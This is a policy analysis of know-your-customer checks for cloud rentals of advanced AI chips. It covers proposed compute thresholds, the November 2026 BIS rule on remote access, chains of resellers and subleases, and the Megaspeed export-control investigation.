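The provider also asks what the customer will use the chips for. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the customer declares its line of business, the work it plans to run and the regions where it will operate, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. An auditor with local knowledge then compares the declaration with company filings and accounts. If the customer plans to rent the chips to others, Egan and Heim propose that the provider also look into those users.

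The Singapore firm says it will train a customer-service model for Southeast Asian languages. Its order is for 2.16 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4.3 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If the firm's accounts show annual sales of $1 million, the provider should ask where the money comes from. Egan and Heim's signs of high risk include an unclear source of funds and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

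A believable purpose is weak evidence, because anyone setting up a front company can choose a business that needs a lot of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low" for effectiveness. The check is more useful for catching careless lies.

### Which customers get the closer checks?

A provider can't investigate everyone who rents one chip for an afternoon, so Egan and Heim would reserve the full procedure for customers whose total computing operations exceed a threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 and reviewing the threshold regularly.

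Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the total without looking at the customer's work. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds in use}$$

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. If it is 40%, the Singapore firm's order comes to

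$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

That is about 3% of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order would have required a report. The firm would have to keep the cluster busy for almost eight years to reach it. The rule in force since November 2026 instead uses a threshold based on capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s, which the Singapore firm's order would exceed on the first day.

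If the threshold is on total operations, the provider has to track each customer's running total. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that staff have time to finish the checks, and cutting off any customer that reaches 100% without having passed them. They expected few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, because orders this large usually go through a sales team and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

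A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its work across accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure how fast a customer computes as well as its total operations. A developer that trains a model in stages at three providers may stay below the limit on total operations at each one, but it still needs a large cluster for each stage.

Providers could also compare customer lists, but US competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

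### What the provider can see

Once the customer has access, the provider can watch for signs that the customer's answers were untrue. Heim and colleagues reviewed what providers can observe and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Who is using the account, and from where | Much of it |
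| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | To some extent, probably by making the work slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The type and amount of work, in more detail | To some extent, probably by making the work slower |
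| Code, data and model settings | No | What the customer is building | The provider normally can't look |

Training a large model leaves a recognizable pattern. Many chips run at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in a regular way, with little traffic to the outside world. If a customer said it would only run a finished chatbot, a provider that saw this pattern would have good reason to ask more questions. It would also have good reason if a customer that claimed to have no staff in Beijing frequently logged in from there, although a VPN could hide the customer's location.

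Software can do some of this sorting. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which it identified AI work across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. At that rate, a provider that classified 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong. The researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a provider would face, and real customers may disguise their work. It is easier to justify calling a customer about such a result than reporting the customer to the government.

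Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip to keep even the provider from reading the customer's data. This makes inspection harder, but it might one day let a customer prove a fact, such as which data it did not use, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated this in commercial use.

### Refusing and reporting

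The Johor provider now knows that its applicant has a parent company in Beijing and wants more chips than the current rule allows without a licence. The provider can refuse the order or apply to BIS for one. The applicant has not necessarily done anything wrong, since it answered truthfully.

Egan and Heim propose that providers report high-risk applicants to the government and keep records of refusals as well as approvals. Refusal records could help investigators if a refused applicant's owners later applied to another provider under a different name.

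If the provider accepts a customer and later discovers a lie, it can close the account. Providers already do this routinely.

However, refusing this order would cost the provider about $4.3 million in sales, so it has a reason not to check the customer too closely. This conflict of interest is greater when a provider has a financial stake in its customer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon does in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports, and call for more outside scrutiny.

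Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits of the checks that chip exporters make. BIS could compare the audit reports with export licences and shipping records to see whether a company had left out a large buyer. This comparison would not work as well for cloud customers, because nothing is shipped to them. An auditor would need the provider's billing records and logs of who used which chips, which are more sensitive.

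### From hackers to AI developers

US plans for customer checks began as a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers. *Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump signed on his last full day in office in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to require US infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order covered far more than AI chips, because "infrastructure" means rented processing, storage and networks.

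In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed light checks for ordinary cloud customers and much deeper ones for the few that use enough computing power to train leading models. President Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October and required a report when a foreign customer used an American provider to train a very large model.

On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to implement both orders. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Clifford Chance's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) reports that providers would also have had to certify their verification programmes to the department every year, and that violations would have carried civil and criminal penalties. The Secretary of Commerce could have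 exempted some providers and restricted customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Companies would have had a year to set up their programmes.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and colleagues published that March, favoured a narrower scheme covering only the development and use of the most advanced AI models, but it suggested checking American developers as well as foreign ones. Including American developers makes sense if the aim is to oversee dangerous models, since an American company could also build one, but it matters less for export control.

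The proposed rule appears to have stalled. A tracking site lists no final version of the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). President Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, and a 2026 notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency behind that order for another year, so Commerce could probably still revive the identity checks.

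BIS meanwhile approached the problem through export law. The red flags in its guidance for exporters include an order that does not fit the buyer's business and equipment that does not suit the declared site. In May 2025, BIS warned that helping to train an AI model could itself require a licence. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the warning applies to US persons who help train a model for a company headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, knowing that the training will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

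The warning gave American cloud providers a reason to take red flags seriously, but it did not cover ordinary commercial work. A provider that believed the Singapore firm was training a customer-service model would have had nothing to report, even if it knew the firm's parent company was in Beijing.

### What providers collect for their own purposes

In 2023, Egan and Heim wrote that US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Heim and colleagues examined the published policies, dated 2022 to 2024, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and three smaller companies, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda. They found that providers typically already collected names, identity documents, bank and card details, tax numbers, and the locations and devices from which people logged in.

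Cloud providers used the information they collected about customers to send accurate bills, sell more services and detect fraud. None of those purposes requires a provider to trace a Cayman Islands holding company to an owner in Beijing, so a provider may never ask a customer that pays on time who owns it.

Cloud companies probably still varied in how they verified customers in 2026. In March of that year, Latham & Watkins advised them to consider screening their existing customers, checking the locations of IP addresses and logging who used which resources, which suggests that some were not yet doing all of this.

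### Privacy

Customers may worry that identity checks will lead to inspection of their work. *Compute Monitoring*, a law review article, warns that governments could require providers to go beyond billing and usage records and disclose what customers are computing.

Egan and Heim reply that a provider could run their scheme without access to the customer's code or data, relying instead on the customer's own answers and on records such as chip types and chip-hours. That is a good answer for the scheme they designed, but a later government could still ask for more information. Pressure to do so is easy to foresee, because a customer's stated purpose is the hardest answer for a provider to verify.

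Sending foreign customers' details to the US government also raises legal problems. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which could then share some of the information. This might satisfy European courts, but it would be slower and depend on the ally's cooperation.

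### The burden on providers

i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposed rule had no coherent scope and did not explain what an adequate programme would look like. It also argued that the definition of a provider ignored which companies actually have access to customer information. These are serious problems for a small web-hosting company with thousands of customers who each pay a few dollars a month.

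A threshold exempts most customers from verification. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to affect only a few customers of large companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which can afford compliance staff. A threshold as low as 750 chips could also cover customers of small neoclouds, which may be less able to afford such staff. These neoclouds would have fewer customers to check than a web host, but each check could involve company registers in several countries.

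### Moving to foreign clouds

Egan and Heim acknowledge that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with lighter rules. They would start by asking allies to adopt similar checks, and would threaten to withhold American chips only from countries that refuse. The November 2026 rule uses foreign dependence on American chips directly, by attaching conditions to the chips in foreign data centers.

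A company that rents a few ordinary servers can easily switch cloud providers. A customer that needs 1,000 linked AI chips has fewer providers to choose from, and if most of them use American chips, it may face the same questions again. The objection that customers can avoid verification by switching will become stronger as clouds with non-American chips improve.

### What bank checks have achieved

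*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes denying large amounts of computing power to any unverified user, and calls customer checks for AI a natural extension of their "success in finance". The history Egan and Heim give supports a more modest claim.

US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and regulators failed to enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid attention broke large sums into smaller ones. Shell companies still hindered investigators decades later.

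This is fairly good evidence that penalties make companies carry out checks. It does not show how much money laundering the checks prevented, since a bank can file more reports without stopping more criminals. By 2022, US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to comply with financial-crime rules.

Cloud providers would have far fewer large customers to investigate than banks do, which makes their task easier in one way. But banks can draw on an international system that took decades to build. Egan and Heim count 166 national financial intelligence units that exchange information about suspicious customers. A cloud provider in Johor that has doubts about a Cayman Islands holding company has no comparable network to consult.

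## What does the 2026 US rule on remote access add?

Since 19 November 2026, US export law has treated some large rentals of AI chips abroad much like sales. Under BIS's rule on remote access, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows the data centre will give companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence instead.

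BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

### What counts as a large rental?

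The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip performance in US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles it because engineers usually count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

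$$2 \times 495 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800.$$

With 8-bit numbers, the H100 is twice as fast and the TPP comes out the same. To get the aggregate, BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips in a group. The limit in H100s is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 759.5.$$

| H100s available to restricted-country companies | Aggregate TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 chips | 126,400 | No |
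| 759 chips at one site | 11,992,200 | No |
| 760 chips at one site | 12,008,000 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12,640,000 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two unlinked sites | 6,320,000 per site | No |
| 1,000 chips at one site | 15,800,000 | Yes |

The rented server in Malaysia reaches about 1% of the limit, assuming it has the usual eight chips. If a newer chip had twice the H100's TPP, 380 of them would be enough to exceed the limit.

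Linked data centers are separate sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count those sites together, and to decide whether to keep the chips that serve restricted-country customers separate.

Only the computing power available to restricted-country companies counts toward the limit, so a data center with 20,000 H100s can rent them 700 without reaching it. How to count several such customers is less clear. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that restricted-country companies receive at a data center, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount provided to "a" restricted-country company. Three unrelated Chinese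 companies each renting 300 H100s in one building would exceed the limit on the first reading but not on the second, so a cautious operator would add their rentals together.

WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that the new rule formally rescinds, would have let companies ship up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to one recipient without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The two limits are only loosely comparable, because the older one covered annual shipments and the new one covers capacity that particular customers can use.

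The limit is on capacity, so the length of the rental does not matter. If the Singapore firm rented 750 H100s for a year, it would stay below the limit and get about three times as much computing as it would from the 1,000 it wanted for 90 days. But a capacity limit is simple to apply, because the provider can check it when the order arrives and does not have to keep a running total of operations, as it would under Egan and Heim's scheme.

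### The seller has to ask about the data center's customers

Previously, a chip exporter screened its buyer, and a cloud provider that bought chips decided how closely to screen its own customers. Under the new rule, the exporter's position depends on the cloud provider's checks.

For example, an American server builder might want to sell 2,000 H100s to a neocloud in Japan, a sale that would not otherwise need a licence. The seller must first find out how the neocloud checks its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. It must keep this information in case BIS asks for it. If the answers show no restricted use, the seller can ship without a licence. It must also warn the neocloud that later giving restricted-country companies more than 12 million TPP would require BIS's permission.

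If the neocloud cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume the seller has the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is slightly milder, calling the missing information a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. On either account, a seller that ships with neither an answer nor a licence takes a serious legal risk.

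The presumption gives the data center a commercial reason to verify its customers, since it may not be able to buy more chips otherwise. An honest data center could still struggle to answer, for example because it has promised its customers confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need.

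Sellers have to ask about more than where a customer is headquartered. Holland & Knight thinks the rule may treat control, as well as ownership, as a sign of who the ultimate parent is. That could matter for a Singapore company that has no parent but is controlled by an investor in Shanghai. The rule also covers computing power that a customer from an unrestricted country uses to train models for, or supply models to, a company from a restricted country. A Japanese software company with no Chinese owners could therefore be a problem customer because of its clients.

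The rule joins the two approaches by using control over chip supply to make data centers check their customers. It does not require chips to report their location or prove their identity. If a data center's checks miss a front company, the chip seller will probably miss it too, because the seller relies on the data center's information.

Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have also begun asking clients in the region who uses their chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian news site The Insider in *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*. Lenders also reportedly froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If the report is right, a data center that refuses to identify its users may lose its financing as well as its chip supply.

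### Chips that are already abroad

BIS treats a change to a prohibited use, even when the chips stay in place, as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law already covers. Otherwise, a data center could avoid the rule by truthfully saying that it had no Chinese customers, receiving the chips and signing a contract with a Chinese company the next day.

The data center's owner or operator must get a licence for such a change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centers run by American companies are not exempt. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because this rule counts even the small share of American content that export rules often disregard in foreign products.

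Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. They must have the licence by then, so a slow decision by BIS could interrupt a service even if the operator applied promptly.

The consequence of missing the deadline is unclear. A data center that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off new chips than a penalty for the existing service. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP limit.

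The threat should be effective against an expanding neocloud that needs thousands of new American chips, but it is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it wants.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI to decide which products or videos to show people. A data center can provide computing power for these "commercial recommender systems" without a licence, even above the limit, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS allows this because it believes such systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

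The definition covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and it excludes any system that generates new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s to recommend shoes, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to write product descriptions.

That distinction may be hard to enforce. A customer can use the same H100s to rank videos one day and train a language model the next. Usage patterns may not reveal the switch, because training a large recommender system can also keep many chips busy. The exemption therefore depends heavily on what the customer says the chips are for, and a false statement could exempt thousands of chips from the limit.

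### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

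The country requirement helps with chip tracking as well as customer verification. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it covers transfers "to or within" the five countries. If the neocloud in Johor wanted to sell 300 of its chips to another Malaysian company, it would have to apply to BIS, which would then learn who the new owner was. That could help BIS track resold chips, though a smuggler presumably wouldn't apply.

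Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need these country licences, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. An American cloud company's site in Johor could therefore receive chips without a country licence, but it would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies.

BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports. The Insider reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. BIS may find it hard to inspect a foreign provider's customer records without local help.

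### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. The agency already restricted chip exports to companies headquartered in China, and the new rule addresses the same concern for chips those companies would use remotely.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's rules, allows it to control exports of goods, software and technology, but the new rule also appears to regulate a service that a foreign company provides with chips it already has. BIS said in its 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule substantially narrows that position but does not entirely reverse it.

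The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services by extending the 2018 statute to cover it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It then needed the Senate's approval, and it had not become law when WilmerHale published its analysis on 18 November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

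BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. That is awkward for BIS now, but it does not settle whether BIS already had the authority, since an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has. The rule seems legally strongest when someone exports a chip knowing that a company from a restricted country will use it. It is probably weakest where it requires data centers to get a licence to continue existing services, because nothing is being shipped and the rule does not specify which prohibition applies.

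BIS also now maintains that its October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered chips for a data center where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies to report themselves if they broke the restriction.

Many companies had understood the law differently. Legal 500 states that before November 2026, export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive prohibition. The commentary overstates BIS's position by suggesting that it now considers all such rentals since 2023 illegal, because the claim about remote users applies only above the 50% mark. Still, companies had good reason to be surprised,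 given BIS's earlier opinions.

The older control could still matter because it depends on the share of a data center that a customer rents, while the new limit depends on the amount of computing power. If a data center has 1,000 H100s and a Chinese company rents 600, the rental is 9.48 million TPP, which is below the new limit but more than 50% of the total. If the data center has 20,000 H100s and the company rents 5,000, the rental is far above the new limit but only 25% of the total. Under BIS's interpretation, an exporter that knows of either plan needs a licence.

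### Smaller rentals and American data centers

The rule does not regulate most remote access below both limits. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers with large data centers, 2,800 in total, without any provider supplying 12 million TPP. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across all four. The company could still run finished models or four smaller training projects, and each provider might not know about the other three.

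It is unclear how the rule would apply if the customer connected the sites itself. The definition of linked data centers seems to be written for a single operator's network, but it includes digital links, and the customer's own software could divide work among the four clusters. BIS could argue that this makes them linked. A provider would struggle to detect this arrangement, so it might not have the knowledge that the rule requires.

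Chips inside the United States also seem to be outside the new control, because the rule regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. If the Singapore firm rented its 1,000 H100s in Virginia, nobody would have exported them. Under the stalled 2024 proposal on customer identification, the cloud provider would at least have had to establish who the customer was. The older restrictions on helping with weapons or military intelligence would still apply. For ordinary commercial work, the firm might therefore need a licence to use H100s in Malaysia but not in the United States.

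## What happens when rented computing power is rented out again?

When a cloud provider verifies a customer, it learns about the company that signed the contract. If that company rents the chips to someone else, the provider may have a complete file on its customer and still not know who is using its machines.

Renting out rented chips is often ordinary business. A company may reserve chips for a year and then need only half of them, or a cloud provider that has run out of chips may lease some from a competitor. But each extra contract puts another company between the chips' owner and the final user.

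### Forms of onward supply

In a wholesale lease, one cloud provider rents a block of chips to another, which sells the computing power under its own name. In a sublease, a customer that has reserved more chips than it needs rents out the rest. That customer might be a software company that has never had to verify a customer of its own.

A broker matches providers that have chips with tenants that want them. If the broker only makes introductions, the tenant signs with the provider, which can run its usual checks. If the broker rents the chips itself and then rents them out at a higher price, it is a reseller. A marketplace lists chips from many owners, and its terms determine how much each owner learns about the tenants.

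Other companies use rented chips to train a model for a client, or to run a finished model and sell its answers. The client never logs in to a rented server, so the cloud provider's records list only the company in between.

| Form | Who contracts with the final user | Who can identify the final user | Where the provider's or owner's record stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale lease | The second cloud provider | The second cloud provider | At the second cloud provider |
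| Sublease | The customer that reserved the chips | That customer, if it asks | At that customer |
| Broker that makes introductions | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | It reaches the final user |
| Broker that resells | The broker | The broker | At the broker |
| Marketplace | The marketplace or the chips' owner | The marketplace, if it checks identities | Often at the marketplace |
| Training or model output | The AI service company | The AI service company | At the AI service company |

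Hardware sales give a rough idea of how much computing power could be rented out again. Nvidia's 2025 revenue from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand was around $104 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reportedly Freezes AI Chip Shipments to Southeast Asian Countries*. Nvidia's main customers there are data center operators that rent out computing power, some of it to companies in China. The revenue figure does not show how much of that computing power the operators' customers rent to others.

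### A chain from owner to tenant

Suppose a Malaysian investment company owns 1,000 H100s and leases them to a neocloud in Johor. The neocloud rents 400 of them to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The reseller rents all 400 to the Singapore software firm whose parent company is in Beijing.

| Link | Contracts with | What it sees in ordinary business | What it knows about the software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
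| Owner | The neocloud | Purchase records, serial numbers, lease payments | Nothing |
| Neocloud | The owner and the reseller | Allocation logs, power use, the reseller's bills | Perhaps the IP addresses its staff use |
| Reseller | The neocloud and the software firm | The tenant's name, payments and chip-hours | Its name, and its parent company if the reseller asked |
| Tenant | The reseller | Its own code, data and clients | Its owners and its purpose |

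The neocloud has the best technical records but doesn't know the tenant's name. The reseller does, but it may have no access to the machines. The chips never leave Johor, so a location check would not reveal a problem.

According to Mondaq, when BIS wrote its now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, it recognized that different parties might own a data center, guard the building, own the servers, manage their digital security and use the computing power. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (Robson, 2025) warns that even a company that only hosts other people's servers may be liable if its tenants or sub-tenants bring in restricted chips or sanctioned users. It advises hosts to know who owns each chip, who has access to it and for what purpose.

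Renting through several companies also makes it harder to add up what one tenant is using. Suppose the software firm rents another 400 H100s through a second reseller, which gets them from the same neocloud. The firm now has 800 H100s, which exceeds the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP. Each reseller knows of only 400, and the neocloud sees two customers with no apparent connection to each other or to China. The neocloud could find out that the firm was over the limit only if both resellers gave it their tenants' names.

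### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. It rents Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia, according to The Associated Press (2026). Many companies thought such rentals were legal before November 2026, but BIS now disputes this for data centers where a restricted-country company was the main user. US authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted the chips themselves to China.

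The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean authorities conducted an on-site check and interviewed a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The two departments announced no criminal charges against Megaspeed when they published this timeline on 17 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

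Nvidia had tried to do its own checks. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months after reaching a data center, and that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, he said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from its inspectors. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list.

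Blocking an inspection is a serious warning sign, but it does not prove that chips are missing. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. He acknowledged that chips had reached China, but said they were diverted "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". That is plausible because a chip can pass through many companies, but it is also convenient for Nvidia because it puts the diversion several sales away from the company. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations, though a person familiar with the matter said the company was not a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

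On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. During those months, a server reseller screening Megaspeed against the list would have found no match. The department also listed six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all with some link to Megaspeed, according to an official cited in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). They include a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

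Suppliers now need a licence to send the listed companies anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will normally refuse it, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were involved in diversion or would become involved. It did not have to prove that any of them had smuggled a chip.

The notice left out a footnote that BIS often uses to extend such restrictions to foreign-made goods. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, therefore questioned whether the notice could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. BIS replied that existing rules already covered advanced chips made abroad. That seems right, because a separate worldwide control on those chips remains in force, according to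 National Law Review.

The listing may be less effective against renting. It restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and BIS has long held that renting out computing power does not ordinarily supply any of these. Another cloud provider might therefore still be able to rent chips to Megaspeed, which could rent them out again, unless the November rule applied.

Accounts conflict over whether Indonesian police have searched Megaspeed's local company. An unnamed senior official told The Straits Times that police had searched it earlier in 2026 and found server racks but no AI chips (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). He said investigators believed that much of the hardware Megaspeed had bought went through Indonesia to China. But the police said on 17 November that they had received a request from the FBI and had not yet carried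 out any searches (*Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment*, The Business Times, 2026). The evidence for the FBI's interest is therefore stronger than the evidence for the empty racks.

The newspaper's own visit is more reliable evidence of how hard such a company can be to trace. The Straits Times found that Megaspeed's Indonesian company was not on the tenant list at its registered address. A receptionist said the company worked from the office of another data center business. An employee there said Megaspeed also rented space in an industrial estate outside Jakarta, in a facility owned by a third company. None of this is illegal, but an inspector who had only the registered address would not have known about the industrial estate.

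### Duties passed down by contract

The owner of the chips in Johor could use its lease to require the neocloud to ask permission before renting to a reseller, keep the names of everyone who uses the chips, and let an auditor see those names. The neocloud could put the same terms in its contract with the reseller. If every company in the chain did this, each one that rented the chips out again would have a duty to identify the tenant.

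The November rule requires something similar at the point of sale. A company that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that it has to follow BIS's customer-checking guidance, according to National Law Review. If the recipient sells the chips, it presumably has to tell the next owner too. Renting them out does not obviously trigger the same duty, so a neocloud's customers may not be told about the guidance unless their contracts mention it.

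These contracts also depend on someone willing and able to enforce them. A reseller that hides a tenant is in breach, but the neocloud has to discover the hidden tenant, and it loses revenue if it cuts the reseller off. When Megaspeed blocked Nvidia's inspections, Nvidia's known response was to refuse further sales. Refusing sales would put pressure on a company that wants more chips, but it does not recover the chips already delivered or show who is using them.

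Nvidia took a much less selective approach in November 2026, when it reportedly told manufacturing partners, including Dell and Super Micro, to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it assessed whether its partners there met US requirements (Loizos, *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). The pause also affects data centers that know who their users are.

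### Looking through to the final user

A look-through duty requires a company to find out who is behind its immediate customer. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes BIS guidance from May 2025 that warned providers about training AI models "by or for" companies from certain countries. That warning concerned weapons and military intelligence, but the November rule also covers commercial work. The rule applies to indirect access through an intermediary, so The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

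Chip sellers must ask about the customer checks of overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China. National Law Review describes these inquiries as running "two layers deep". The Associated Press reported that the data centers themselves must identify their end users, which makes the duty sound more direct than it is.

In the Johor chain, the seller would look at the neocloud and its customer, the reseller, but the software firm is one layer further down. If the reseller is an ordinary Malaysian company with Malaysian owners, the neocloud could truthfully answer every question about the reseller's ownership without mentioning the firm. But the licence requirement covers indirect access, so the firm's rental still counts towards the limit. A licence may therefore depend on a tenant that the standard questions would not reveal.

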